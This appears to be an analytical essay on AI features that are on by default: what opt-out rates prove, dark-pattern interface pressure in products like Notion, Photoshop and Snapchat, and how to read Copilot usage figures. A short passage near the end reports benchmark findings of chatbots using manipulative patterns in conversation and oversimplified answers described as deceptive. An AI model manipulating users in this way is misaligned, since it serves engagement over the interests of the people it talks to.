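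Saying a feature is "on" can mean that a button is visible or that a model is running. Someone who has ignored an assistant's button for a year and someone who presses it every day both count as having kept the feature.

People can't always turn a feature off. WhatsApp users can't remove Meta AI, and at work an administrator often decides. Where there is no off switch, people can refuse the assistant only by giving up the whole product. Staying on WhatsApp therefore shows only that they prefer WhatsApp with Meta AI to no WhatsApp.

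The claim that few people turn a feature off relies on a count that only the company can make, and that count misses people who avoid the feature without using the company's off switch. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 American users of Google's Chrome browser for two weeks early in 2026 and gave them an extension that could alter Google's pages. One group searched as usual, a second had its AI Overviews removed, and the extension sent a third to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search page, for every search. Many people in the third group uninstalled the extension, even though doing so before the two weeks were up meant losing a bonus. Others installed a second extension to get around the redirect.

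These people also show that step 4 is sometimes right. When a change is large and unwelcome, people notice it and go to some trouble to undo it. So if hardly anyone turns a feature off, it is unlikely that most users both notice and hate it.

Step 4 is much weaker for features that people barely notice. In the group without AI Overviews, over 95% of participants said they had seen no change or were unsure, as did over 95% of those whose pages had not changed. The two groups were equally satisfied with Google. If people don't notice that a feature has gone, they can't have been deciding to keep it when they left it on. However, the absence of AI Overviews was easy to miss, because they had appeared on only about 42% of searches and the extension closed the gap they left. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) also points out that these answers reach more than two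 billion users, who may not realise that AI wrote them.

Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, applies similar reasoning to websites. Until 2026, a site could keep its text out of AI Overviews only by losing some of its traffic from ordinary search. On 31 August, Google gave every site a setting that removes it from AI Overviews and, according to Google, does not affect its search ranking. Liu looked at sites that had already blocked the programs AI companies use to collect text. After a week, AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of those with full records, and by mid-November there was still no sign of sites leaving. Liu concludes that the sites' presence in AI Overviews "reflects a choice".

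This is more convincing for websites than it would be for phone owners. Large publishers watch their search traffic closely and have money at stake, and even those who had written their blocking rules by hand stayed. But a small site whose owner never opened Google's settings would look the same in the data as one whose owner considered leaving and decided against it. And a deliberate choice to stay does not necessarily mean that a publisher likes AI Overviews. As Liu notes, a site that leaves on its own achieves little, because Google replaces it with another source. Every publisher could therefore have good reason to stay, even if all of them would prefer that AI Overviews did not exist.

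### What the percentages can prove

A little algebra shows how much we can learn from the number of people who keep a feature. Let v be the feature's value to a user, compared with not having it, and let c be the cost of changing the setting, both in cents. A user wants the feature if v is above zero, and v is negative for someone the feature annoys.

If the feature is off by default, users turn it on only if it is worth the trouble of changing the setting, so turning it on shows that v is at least c. If it is on by default, they turn it off only if the nuisance is greater than that trouble, so leaving it on shows only that v is at least −c. A person who mildly dislikes the feature would therefore still leave it on.

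Suppose a company assigns users at random to the two starting points. When the feature starts off, 20% turn it on. When it starts on, 90% keep it. Users then fall into three types:

| Value to the user | If it starts off | If it starts on | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least c | Turns it on | Leaves it on | 20% |
| Between −c and c | Leaves it off | Leaves it on | 70% |
| Below −c | Leaves it off | Turns it off | 10% |

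The 20% want the feature and the 10% don't. The other 70% keep whatever the default is, so their behaviour doesn't show how many of them want it. The share of all users who want the feature could be anywhere from 20% to 90%.

Most companies that turn a feature on for everyone have no group for whom it started off, so they can't set a lower limit on how many people want it. If 90% of people leave the feature on, the share who want it could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. Arguing that people want the feature because they leave it on treats that maximum as a minimum.

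In *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020) studied a trial in which an electricity company invited some households to join a plan with prices that varied over time, and enrolled others by default. Those enrolled by default could leave with only a phone call or a visit to a website. Fowlie and colleagues estimated that more than 70% of customers did not leave but would not have joined by themselves.

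The range of 20% to 90% depends on some assumptions:

- The two groups are alike. Random assignment takes care of this, but a comparison between the people who turned on Recall and the people who kept Apple Intelligence would not.
- People change the setting on purpose. Someone who turns a feature on by accident during set-up does not count as wanting it.
- The default does not alter what the feature seems to be worth. Implied advice and attachment both suggest that it sometimes does.
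- People know the feature's value. Someone who turns on an assistant after seeing an impressive advertisement may be disappointed, and someone who turns it off after one bad answer may miss many good ones.

Everyone who deliberately changed the setting had noticed it, so the range still holds even if many other users had not. But people who have never noticed the setting reveal nothing about v by leaving it alone, not even that it is above −c.

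A bad default can do more harm when users don't think to change it. Suppose finding and changing the setting takes one minute, worth about 33 cents at $20 an hour. If all users were attentive, nobody who left the feature on would lose more than 33 cents by it, so an easy off switch would make an unwanted default almost harmless. A person who has no use for a summary and spends three seconds a day getting past it would save more than a minute within three weeks by turning it off. If she never thinks to look for a switch, she loses about 18 minutes over a year, worth $6. One minute is also an optimistic estimate, because *Imposing AI* (2025) found that applications often let people turn an AI feature off only temporarily.

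An estimate of how many users never think about their settings can narrow the range. Suppose a third of users never do, as Allcott and colleagues' model suggests for search engines, and that this third values the feature much as everyone else does. All the changes then come from the other two-thirds, of whom 30% turn the feature on when it starts off and 85% keep it on when it starts on. This narrows the share of users who want the feature to between 30% and 85%, which could still be a minority or a majority.

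### The case for turning it on

The best defence of default-on is compatible with all this and rests on the companies' point that people cannot value what they have not tried. If so, the 20% is itself misleading, because people who leave a new feature off are guessing that they wouldn't like it. If those guesses are too pessimistic, low uptake will suggest that people wouldn't like the feature when many of them would.

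The search experiment supports this defence. When the researchers simply asked Google users to choose, 1.2% chose Bing. Of those who were paid $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it. People who strongly preferred Google could turn the money down, so the two groups are not a perfect match, but the difference is too large for that to explain. The paid group's average rating of the two search engines also rose by half a point from −1.4, on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Two-thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected.

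People therefore learned something from two weeks' use that asking them in advance could not have revealed. But most of them still went back to Google when the researchers asked them to choose after the trial. Allcott and colleagues used their model to estimate that if every browser started with Bing, users would lose the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many who strongly preferred Google would never switch back. If browsers started with Bing and later showed a screen asking people to choose, Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points and users would be about as well off as before. These results are simulated and concern a rival search engine rather than an extra feature, but they suggest that an unfamiliar default does most of its harm when nobody later asks users to choose.

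The defence therefore justifies turning a feature on for a while and then asking users whether they want to keep it. It justifies leaving the feature on indefinitely only if nearly everyone would say yes. A company could test this by randomly assigning new users to four groups. The feature is initially off for one group and on for another, and both groups can change it in the settings. The third group spends a month with the feature off and the fourth spends a month with it on. Both then see a screen with equally prominent buttons for on and off, neither preselected. The percentages below are invented to show what each side should expect.

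| Group | Share with the feature on, if trying it reveals its value | Share with the feature on, if people just leave it on |
|---|---|---|
| Starts off | 20% | 20% |
| Off for a month, then asked | 30% | 30% |
| On for a month, then asked | 80% | 35% |
| Starts on | 90% | 90% |

Both columns show 90%, so this figure can't settle the dispute. The useful comparison is between the two groups that have to choose, because they see the same screen at the same time and differ only in whether they have tried the feature.

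A month's use might also make people attached to the feature even if it doesn't help them. To reduce this problem, the company could turn the feature off for everyone in those two groups a week before asking, so that anyone who wants to keep it has to turn it back on. The company should also count the people who stop using the product and measure whether the feature saves any time, because people can misjudge a tool even after a month.

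Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, or even the simpler comparison of opt-in with opt-out, for an AI feature in 2025 or 2026. The nearest experiments vary something else. Agarwal and Sen varied whether AI Overviews appeared, and participants had no setting to change. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a similar test by the Washington Post, which showed 10,922 readers an AI answer above the search results on its site and 26,639 others the ordinary results. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people solving puzzles got no AI help, help when they pressed a button, or help after they had been idle for a while. This comes close, but the researchers assigned each person's kind of help, so nobody had a default to keep or reject. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) relies on the default effect without testing it. Its designers made a certain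 kind of AI writing suggestion the default because earlier research showed that people tend to stay with defaults.

Companies could easily run the missing experiment on default settings. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes how an online retail platform tested seven uses of generative AI by comparing randomly assigned groups with and without them. The tests ranged from 30,000 to 13 million subjects. Microsoft, Google and Apple could test a default on a tiny fraction of their users, and may already have done so privately.

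## Interface pressure: prominence, repeated prompts and accidental use

People can leave an assistant on for a year without using it. Companies that want them to use it enlarge its button, repeat the button in several places, show reminders, or attach the assistant to a key that people already press for something else. Some of this is unavoidable, because every button has to go somewhere. It is hard to say when it becomes objectionable, particularly if the company hides nothing.

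### Ninety examples from 53 interfaces

The researchers Anaëlle Beignon, Thomas Thibault and Nolwenn Maudet documented these designs in *Imposing AI*. From September 2024 they saved a screenshot and a description of each new AI-related change they came across in their own software. They also asked colleagues, friends, family and Mastodon users for examples, and kept others they saw on social media. After four months they had 90 examples from 53 interfaces, including products from Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Adobe. They included only features labelled as AI, in products that had previously worked without generative AI.

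They grouped items that used the same tactic, gave the groups tags such as "takes up space" and "unremovable", and reviewed the collection again to check that they could apply the tags reliably. Then they compared the tactics with a classification of deceptive patterns, which are interface designs that steer users to act in the company's interest and against their own. Many researchers call these dark patterns, a term the designer Harry Brignull introduced in 2010 for tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to".

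The classification comes from Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*. They started with ten lists, half of them from regulators, which contained 245 entries with a great deal of overlap. Merging the duplicates left 65 patterns on three levels. At the top are five broad strategies:

- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that would have changed the user's mind.
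- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be.
- Interface interference uses the layout of the screen to favour some actions over others.
- Forced action makes people do something extra to get what they came for.
- Social engineering plays on urgency or on what other people are supposedly doing, as a countdown timer does.

The middle level describes how a design carries out one of these strategies, and the bottom level describes things a person or program could spot on a screen. The bottom level includes bundling, where buyers may not realise that they can get one product without the other. The ACCC alleges something similar about Copilot and the Classic plan.

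A design can belong in this classification whatever its maker intended. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) instead reserves the term for deliberate designs and calls a bad design that results from inexperience an "anti-pattern". Outsiders can seldom tell whether a design was deliberate. Beignon and colleagues agree with Gray's group that intent is not required, and say they do not claim that anyone meant to do harm.

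### The tactics

Prominence is the simplest form of interface pressure. In Notion, a program for notes and shared documents, AI features took up nearly a third of the toolbar, and when someone selected text, the AI buttons were the ones nearest the cursor. In Acrobat Reader, Adobe offered the same assistant in both side toolbars, the menu bar, a tooltip and a suggested prompt, and again whenever someone selected text. AI icons often moved or had a coloured gradient, while the icons beside them were static and black and white. Gray and colleagues use the term "visual prominence" for a distracting element that competes with the one the user needs.

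Photoshop was the main example of repeated prompts. People who opened it saw a pop-up urging them to "explore the power of generative AI", and when they closed it, a tooltip suggested the same feature. This fits the pattern called nagging, which means repeatedly interrupting people to get them to do something they don't want to do. Two prompts in a row is a mild case. It would be much worse if the prompts came back every morning, but a screenshot can't show whether they did.

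Snapchat kept its assistant's conversation at the top of the chat list, even if the user had never written to it, and nobody could remove it. Ordinary conversations move down the list as others become more recent. This is an example of false hierarchy, in which a designer ranks things that ought to be equal, and it is one of the better matches in the study.

The search engine Qwant is a looser match with "adding steps". It put a large AI answer above its ordinary results, so people had to scroll further to reach them, but those who found what they wanted in the answer took fewer steps than before.

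Notion users could also easily open the assistant by accident, because pressing the space bar could open it, while other commands required a slash. Beignon and colleagues treat this as interference with other work. A closer match in the classification is probably "feedforward ambiguity", where a control does something other than what the user expected. Each accidental opening may also count as use in the company's statistics.

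Several companies made it hard to refuse AI features permanently. Instead of "no", people could choose "maybe later" or "ignore for the moment", which implies that they will eventually accept. New Notion databases came with an AI summary field that users could "ignore" but, unlike the other fields, not delete. Strava, an app for recording exercise, added AI comments to people's workouts with no way to turn them off.

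The remaining tactic is imagery. Designers commonly mark AI features with a spark and shades of mauve, which suggest magic, or give them names such as Copilot, Companion and Leo, which suggest a willing helper. Beignon and colleagues argue that both kinds of imagery lead users to try again after a poor result. They say it is hard to tell when magic has failed, because users were promised nothing specific, and that a helper who does badly may just need better instructions. The researchers did not test this argument on anyone. They also match the helper imagery to a pattern called "cuteness", which is a stretch for the word "Copilot", since Gray and colleagues define the pattern for robots whose appealing looks make people trust them too much.

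The study shows that these designs existed in late 2024. It cannot show how common they were, because the researchers collected what they and people around them happened to see, so they give no counts or percentages. They did not collect a comparison set of new features without AI, which may also arrive with banners and pop-ups. They also did not measure whether users noticed the designs, clicked more because of them or minded them. Researchers have measured such effects for other patterns. *SusBench* (2025) cites a study by Koh and Seah in which countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older shoppers. Beignon and colleagues count turning generative AI on by default as a bad default partly because they regard the technology as environmentally harmful, so someone who disagrees about the harm could accept all 90 observations and still reject that label.

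### Announcing, nudging, deceiving and imposing

Complaints about AI buttons tend to treat four different things as one.

| | What the company does | What it costs to say no | Does it rely on a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing | Tells people that a feature exists | One click at most | No |
| Nudging | Makes the feature easier to see or choose than the alternatives | Almost nothing | No |
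| Deceiving | Gives people a false belief that affects their choice | Often little, for those who know the truth | Yes |
| Imposing | Makes people take the feature, or keep spending effort to avoid it | A lot, or a little again and again | No |

Deception, unlike imposition, would stop working if users knew everything about the design. A subscriber who had known about Microsoft's Classic plan could have switched to it. Snapchat users knew what was at the top of their list, but knowing did not help them move it. A company can also do both at once by making a feature hard to refuse and implying that refusal is impossible.

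Nudging and imposing differ only in degree. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term "nudge", required that people remain free "to go their own way". People are less free if each refusal takes effort and the prompt keeps coming back. The total time a user spends refusing is the time one refusal takes multiplied by the number of refusals. A permanent "no" limits the user to one refusal, while "maybe later" lets the company decide how many times to ask.

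Beignon and colleagues concede that their examples are "not deceptive per se", because users know they are dealing with an AI feature and suffer no immediate damage such as an unintended purchase. They describe the goal as "not deception but enforced adoption". Most of the designs they found impose AI features on users or nudge users towards them.

Qwant called its AI answer a "flash" response, although it appeared long after the ordinary results. Anyone who believed the label was misled about the answer's speed, which is a reason to choose one kind of answer over another.

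Definitions of dark patterns often don't match the practices listed under them. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions from research, legislation and official reports. Several required a trick or a misleading design, but the accompanying lists included practices that can be truthful, such as nagging and forced registration.

### What is wrong if nobody is deceived

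Recognising a manipulative design does not necessarily protect people from it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which users who recognised such designs still said that the designs had influenced them. Some critics, however, as Mathur and colleagues acknowledge, think research on manipulative design makes too much of ordinary pushy selling, which people put up with in shops. On this view, adults can see an AI button for what it is and ignore it.

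The simplest objection to interface pressure is that it wastes people's time and attention. Mathur and colleagues give the example of Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, whose app kept beeping at delivery workers until they agreed to take lower-paid jobs. The workers understood what they were being asked to do, but gave in because refusing was tiring. An AI pop-up is trivial by comparison, but it works in the same way and reaches far more people. However, this objection leaves out the time that pop-ups save. Some people who follow the prompt will save more time than everyone else loses, in which case concern for people's time favors the pop-up.

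An argument from autonomy avoids this calculation. If people have a right to act on their own reasons, a company wrongs them by repeatedly pressing them to change a decision they have already made, even if the assistant would have helped them. That explains why a tenth prompt is worse than the first. Applied strictly, though, this principle would rule out far too much, since every menu puts something first and nearly all advertising tries to change people's minds. Mathur and colleagues see no obvious line between permissible persuasion and a violation of autonomy.

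Beignon and colleagues argue that the wrong lies in the company's power over its users. People chose a program for what it did, built their work around it, and then found that the company had changed it overnight for everyone. They can't keep the old version, and they may not be able to leave without losing files or contacts. Unlike the other objections, this one explains why a huge AI button bothers people in Word but not in a new app. Without a limit, though, it would forbid all updates. A reasonable limit is that the company should not make the things people already did slower or harder. Notion's large toolbar buttons might pass that test, but a space bar that opens the assistant when someone wanted a space does not.

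Pressure can also harm people who never see it. A company that steers its users to its own assistant may keep them from a better one. Mathur and colleagues mention the American case against Microsoft for preventing users from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, from Windows 98 the way they removed other programs. Beignon and colleagues also point to the energy that extra use consumes. These harms would exist even if every user were satisfied, so they are reasons for regulation more than grounds for individual complaints.

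European law can also prohibit a design that deceives no one. Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act*, explain that Article 25 separately prohibits deceiving users, manipulating them, and otherwise distorting or impairing their decisions. They matched 59 known patterns to these three prohibitions and proposed eight design factors for deciding when a pattern breaks the rule. Brenncke (2023), in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, argues that EU law on the subject is fundamentally about autonomy, so applying it requires deciding where acceptable influence ends. Article 25, as Gunawan reproduces it in *Dark Patterns and the AI Era*, addresses "providers of online platforms", which probably excludes a word processor on someone's own computer.

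The objections all apply when someone has clearly refused a feature and the company keeps making them refuse it. The company wastes their time, overrides their decision and exploits the trouble they would have in leaving. The objections don't all apply to a large button that people can ignore. It inconveniences them little and doesn't override their decisions, so the case against it depends mostly on the wider harms.

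### Three hard cases

A notice that appears once, describes what the assistant does and disappears when the user closes it counts as announcing, even if it briefly covers the page. It would be deceiving if it described something the assistant could not do, and nagging if it came back a few days after the user closed it. Timing also matters, because a notice that takes a second to close when someone opens a program can be much more disruptive in the middle of a presentation.

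A shared search box like WhatsApp's is harder to judge. Meta names the assistant in the bar, so it conceals nothing, and people can still find a friend by typing the friend's name. For most of them it is a nudge. But they now have to check whether the box is about to search their chats or send their words to Meta AI, and they may by accident send the company a query meant only for their own messages. A better design would show matching contacts and messages first and run the assistant only after the user taps a separate, clearly labelled button. Even that would mildly impose the assistant on users, because they could not get the old search box back.

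The last case is a summary that appears unasked above a document or a page of search results, with an arrow that folds it away. If the program saves that choice, one click is enough to refuse the summary, and showing it was a nudge. If the summary is open again the next day, people can only hide it each time, and the company is imposing it on them. Either way, the model may already have run before anyone clicks the arrow. A closed panel labelled "Show summary" would make it just as clear that the feature exists, and the model could run only when someone opened it.

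How much an unrequested summary bothers people also depends on whether it is accurate. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to be especially careful about mistakes in features that act without a request, because people "often have less patience" with them. But most participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment did not notice when Google's summaries disappeared, so the burden must be slight for many people. The people with the strongest complaint are the minority who mind the summaries and can't keep them turned off.

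### Why designers want features to be easy to find

Companies defend turning an assistant on by default by arguing that people cannot want what they have never come across. Designers can use the same argument as a good reply to much of this criticism. A new feature starts at a disadvantage because people have habits and don't read release notes. Screen space is limited, so making any feature visible takes space from something else. Beignon and colleagues acknowledge that some designers may be trying to bring AI to people who would not otherwise come across it.

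Making an AI feature visible may not be enough to get people to try it. *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025) describes problems that three product teams found in their own AI features. One was that risk-averse users may see no reason to try the feature. The researchers discuss a remedy called Surprise-Explain-Reward, in which the designer adds something unexpected to make people curious without interrupting them, makes an explanation easy to find, and ensures that those who follow it up benefit. In one of the products, the benefit was learning exactly when to irrigate.

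Suppose, using invented numbers, that closing a notice takes two seconds and that a person who takes up the feature saves an hour over the next year. A single notice then saves users as a group as much time as it takes if one person in 1,800 takes up the feature because of it. That rate is low, and a useful assistant would reach it. Now suppose the company repeats the notice every week for the rest of the year. The 51 reminders take another 102 seconds of each person's time, so they are worthwhile only if they persuade about one in 35 of the people who ignored the first notice. These people are less likely to take up the feature than the original audience because they have already passed it by once.

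Some people dismiss a prompt only because they are busy, so a reminder can be reasonable. It is more likely to be useful if it appears during a task the assistant could help with and includes a way to stop further reminders.

The need to help people discover an assistant justifies announcing it and giving it a prominent button for the first few weeks. It doesn't justify a sixth entry point to the same assistant in Acrobat, because someone who has seen five has already discovered it. Nor does it justify Snapchat's immovable chat or Notion's space bar shortcut, which keep affecting people who discovered the assistant long ago. People also need to be able to find the off switch, so companies that take discoverability seriously would advertise that too. Beignon and colleagues, for example, counted five steps to stop X, the social network, from training AI on a user's data.

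Extra entry points can make it harder for users to discover what an assistant can do. According to Endicott, the Copilot shortcut that Microsoft decided to remove from the Teams chat list opened a stripped-down version of the assistant. People who found Copilot there may have judged it by that weaker version.

Microsoft's clean-up of Notepad raises a different problem, because it makes AI harder to recognise. ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* quotes the company's promise to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", which many users presumably took to mean that the feature would go. PC Gamer's *Microsoft is removing Copilot branding from Photos, Notepad, and more* reports that a preview version of Notepad replaced the Copilot button with a pen icon called "writing tools", which opens the same AI functions. The new name is less intrusive and describes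 the feature better, but it no longer shows that the feature is AI. Someone who wants to avoid AI now has to open the menu to find out. Beignon and colleagues could say that users were not deceived, but only because companies were labelling their AI features so prominently.

### Deception in defaults and ordinary conversation

In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue that deception is moving beyond buttons and pop-ups into default settings, automatic suggestions and ordinary conversation, where it is harder to notice. They borrow the idea of "banal deception" from the media scholar Simone Natale, who uses it for misleading effects that come from a technology's normal operation. For example, a chatbot that writes fluently and sympathetically leads people to treat it as a person who understands them. People contribute to this by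 filling the gaps with what they would expect of a human.

The pressure to use a built-in assistant can continue after someone has opened its panel. When an assistant ends each reply by offering to do another task, the offer serves the same purpose as a pop-up, though it doesn't look like one. *AI Watchdog* cites the DarkBench benchmark, which found manipulative patterns in about half of test conversations with 14 models. The rate in everyday exchanges with Copilot or Gemini may differ, because the benchmark only measures how models behave in tests.

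Narwane and colleagues use a very broad concept of deception in their position paper. They cite a study by Zhan and colleagues in which over-simplified answers were the most frequent kind of deceptive behaviour. Such answers can leave a reader with a false belief, so they fit the ordinary meaning of deception. But Narwane and colleagues also suggest that ease of use makes the deception invisible, and on that basis it is hard to see how anyone could build an honest tool that was pleasant to use. They leave open the question of when assistance becomes deception. Their main example is a lawsuit over a teenager's long and harmful conversations with ChatGPT, which is a more intimate use than asking for help with a spreadsheet.

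Their most useful proposal is for auditors to follow interactions over time instead of examining "static screenshots", which would fill the largest gap in *Imposing AI*. An auditor could open new accounts with Adobe, Notion and Snapchat, refuse the assistant wherever the program allows it, and use each product normally for three months. Recording every later prompt, accidental activation and setting that switched itself back on would show how many times a person has to refuse the assistant.

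## Usage figures and adoption targets

Companies that build assistants into their products publish how many people use the assistants, but seldom how many refuse them. Product teams and employers set targets using the same measures. These figures are engagement metrics, which measure use but not whether it helped. How well they indicate an assistant's worth depends on what each one counts and who has a reason to increase it.

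### What each figure counts

A paid seat is one licence bought for one person, whether or not that person uses it. AlphaStreet's *Microsoft's 16M Copilot Seats Milestone*, an article for investors, calls it "a licensing metric, not a usage metric". Seat counts also reflect employers' decisions rather than employees'. Accenture has more than 740,000 Copilot seats, nearly 4% of those Microsoft had sold by April 2026, and most of the consultants who hold them had no part in the purchase.

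An active user is a person who used a feature at least once in a given day, week or month. One click counts as much as a full day's work, and a longer period makes it easier to qualify. Suppose nobody wants an assistant, but 2% of users open it by accident each day, perhaps by pressing the Copilot key. If an accident one day doesn't change the chance of another the next, the probability that a user goes 30 days without one is 0.98^30, or about 55%. The other 45% or so of users count as monthly active users.

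| Period | Share who count as active |
|---|---|
| Day | 2% |
| Week | 13% |
| Month | 45% |

The monthly result depends on the assumption that each day's key presses are independent. If the same 2% of people pressed the key every day, only 2% would be active in the month, and if nobody ever pressed it twice, 60% would be. Comparing daily users with monthly users exposes the problem, but companies rarely publish both numbers. In the independent case, only about 4% of monthly users are active on a given day, compared with about 70% on an average day for a tool that people use every weekday.

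Retention is the share of people active in one period who are active again in a later one. It can reflect usefulness, since people tend to drop things that don't help them, but it also counts people who return by accident or because their employer requires it. Of this month's accidental users, 45% will also be active next month, because their chance of an accident hasn't changed.

Queries per user is the number of queries divided by the number of active users. It can rise because people find more to ask, or because they have to ask three times to get a usable answer. It can also rise when light users leave. If 80 users make one query a week and 20 make ten, the average is 2.8. If half of the light users stop using the assistant, the average rises to 4, although the total falls from 280 queries to 240.

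The number of active users is still a rough upper limit on how many people an assistant helps, since someone who never opens it gets little from it. Low use is therefore better evidence against an assistant than high use is for it. This limit is of little use for features such as AI Overviews, where a person can count as a user just by running a search.

### Copilot's figures in 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid assistant for businesses, has a list price of $30 per user per month on top of an Office subscription. Subscribers who don't buy it get Copilot Chat, a more limited version, at no extra charge.

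Before January 2026, Microsoft published broad usage totals but not the number of Microsoft 365 Copilot seats it had sold. In October 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that about 900 million people a month used AI in its products and 150 million used one of its Copilots, CIO Dive reported. In January 2026 the company reported 15 million paid seats among 450 million commercial subscribers, or 3.3%. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* that this count excludes home subscribers and people who use only Copilot Chat, of whom Microsoft said there were "multiples more". The three totals count different groups, so all can be correct even though the largest is 60 times the smallest.

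The later figures come from Microsoft's quarterly calls with investors. Microsoft reported over 20 million paid seats in April (Microsoft, 2026) and over 30 million in July (Microsoft, 2026). For October, *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives growth rates instead of a seat total.

| Call | Paid seats | What Microsoft said about use |
|---|---|---|
| January | 15 million | Daily users up tenfold in a year |
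| April | Over 20 million | Queries per user up nearly 20% in a quarter; weekly engagement level with Outlook |
| July | Over 30 million | Conversations per user nearly doubled in a year; weekly engagement on par with Outlook and Teams |
| October | No new total | Daily users up nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year |

Seats doubled in six months, which is fast growth for a product on sale since November 2023. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* adds two cautions about the July figure of 30 million. Large deals tend to close in the last quarter of a company's financial year, when sellers offer discounts. The figure is also only about 6.5% of an estimated 464 million commercial seats, after three years of heavy promotion.

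Microsoft had 470 million commercial seats in October, with or without Copilot, according to Redmond (2026) in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*. Nobody outside the company can say how many of those seats now include Copilot. Millward (2026) notes in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that Microsoft disclosed no new user numbers and talked about revenue and momentum instead. A 50% rise in daily users is impressive if the share of licence holders who use Copilot each day rose from 50% to 75%, but much less so if it rose from 6% to 9%.

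Seat counts are also becoming harder to interpret because Microsoft now sells Copilot in a suite called E7, together with security and management software. It has sold millions of E7 seats. If the Copilot total includes them, some of the seats in that total belong to buyers who wanted the suite and got the assistant with it.

The seat figures offer some evidence of how much building an assistant into existing software helps a company sell it. In January Greg DeMichillie, an analyst whom Foley quotes, compared Copilot's 15 million seats with the roughly 35 million people who paid OpenAI, which has no office suite. He concluded that "Office isn't much of an advantage" in getting people to pay for AI. That looks premature now that the number of Copilot seats has doubled. But the growth seems to come more from very large employers signing contracts than from people trying the free version at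 work and asking for more.

Microsoft also tells investors that its compliance software had recorded over 50 billion Copilot interactions by July. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros considers the number useless as a measure of value, because the software records interactions automatically and many of the interactions are themselves automated. The number is also a running total, so it wouldn't fall even if everybody stopped using Copilot.

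### As much used as Outlook?

In July 2026, several websites reported that only 20–30% of people with a paid Copilot licence used it in a given week. This appears to contradict the claim that weekly engagement with Copilot matches Outlook's, since almost everyone with a work email account presumably opens it every week.

If Microsoft averages engagement over the people who used each product that week, Copilot can match Outlook with far fewer users. For example, suppose 100 employees have both products, and in one week 95 of them open Outlook and 25 open Copilot. If each user opens the product on four days, engagement per active user is identical, though Outlook reached nearly four times as many people.

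Whether Microsoft calculates it this way is unknown. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed*, published the day after the July call, repeats the comparison with a footnote that refers readers to the call, where Nadella gave no definition. Other footnotes in the article are quite precise. One, for example, specifies that a measure covers people who used at least two Copilot features in 28 days.

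Law (2026), in *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams*, observes that outsiders cannot check the claim. The independent figure people usually quote doesn't help, because it covers the separate Copilot app and not Copilot inside Word. Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, counted around six million daily users of that app in February 2026, against 440 million for ChatGPT and 82 million for Gemini.

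#### Where the 20–30% comes from

The lower figure is widely cited, but articles differ on its source. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* and Collab365's *Microsoft will fold every Copilot product into one app this August* attribute it to an internal memo by Jacob Andreou, the executive in charge of Copilot. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* attributes it to "enterprise surveys" in an unnamed report. Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11, but almost nobody is paying* credits an "industry report" and cites the memo only for a quotation.

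Another figure helps show which account is more likely. IDM says the memo also revealed that fewer than 4.5% of commercial seats had Copilot, and that the memo's figures had not been public before. But The Next Web's *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* had printed the 4.5% on 28 June, before the memo became public on 2 July, and anyone could have calculated it in April by dividing 20 million by 450 million. IDM is therefore wrong about at least one of the two figures it calls new. Someone probably combined a story about the memo with one about the surveys, and others copied the result.

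The 20–30% figure is best treated as a survey estimate of unknown quality, not an admission by Microsoft. None of the accounts gives the number of companies surveyed or defines weekly use. If the estimate was right when Microsoft had 20 million seats, four to six million people used paid Copilot each week, about 1% of commercial subscribers.

AlphaStreet's article suggests higher use. It puts daily users at over 12 million early in 2026, when Microsoft had 15 million seats, which would mean about 80% of licence holders used Copilot every day. But the article also says Microsoft has not disclosed what percentage of seats are in use on a given day, so the 12 million figure probably didn't come from Microsoft, which gave only the tenfold increase. Weekly use could be well above 30%, but no published figure establishes the actual level.

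Microsoft defines "high usage" as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month, and Nadella said in July that the time customers take to reach it had fallen from months to days. The threshold is modest, because an organisation would pass it if each employee had a 5.2% chance of opening Copilot on any given day, or about once every 19 days. If each employee instead had a 30% chance of using it in any given week, independently of other weeks, 76% would use it at least once in four weeks, which is close to the threshold. In practice, the same people tend to use it from week to week, so the monthly share would be lower, but an office can still have high monthly use and low weekly use.

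ACORD, an insurance standards body, sent its staff a report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Usage Update last 30 days*, that gives details missing from the investor calls. Of the 93 people with Copilot, 92 had used it in the past month, an active-user rate of 98.9%. The report also breaks down 28 days of use.

| Days with any use, out of 28 | Staff |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1–5 | 23 |
| 6–10 | 31 |
| 11–15 | 22 |
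| 16–20 | 14 |
| 21–28 | 2 |

Between 28% and 42% of the staff used it on an average day, including weekends, which is decent uptake but far below 98.9%.

#### "The right to exist"

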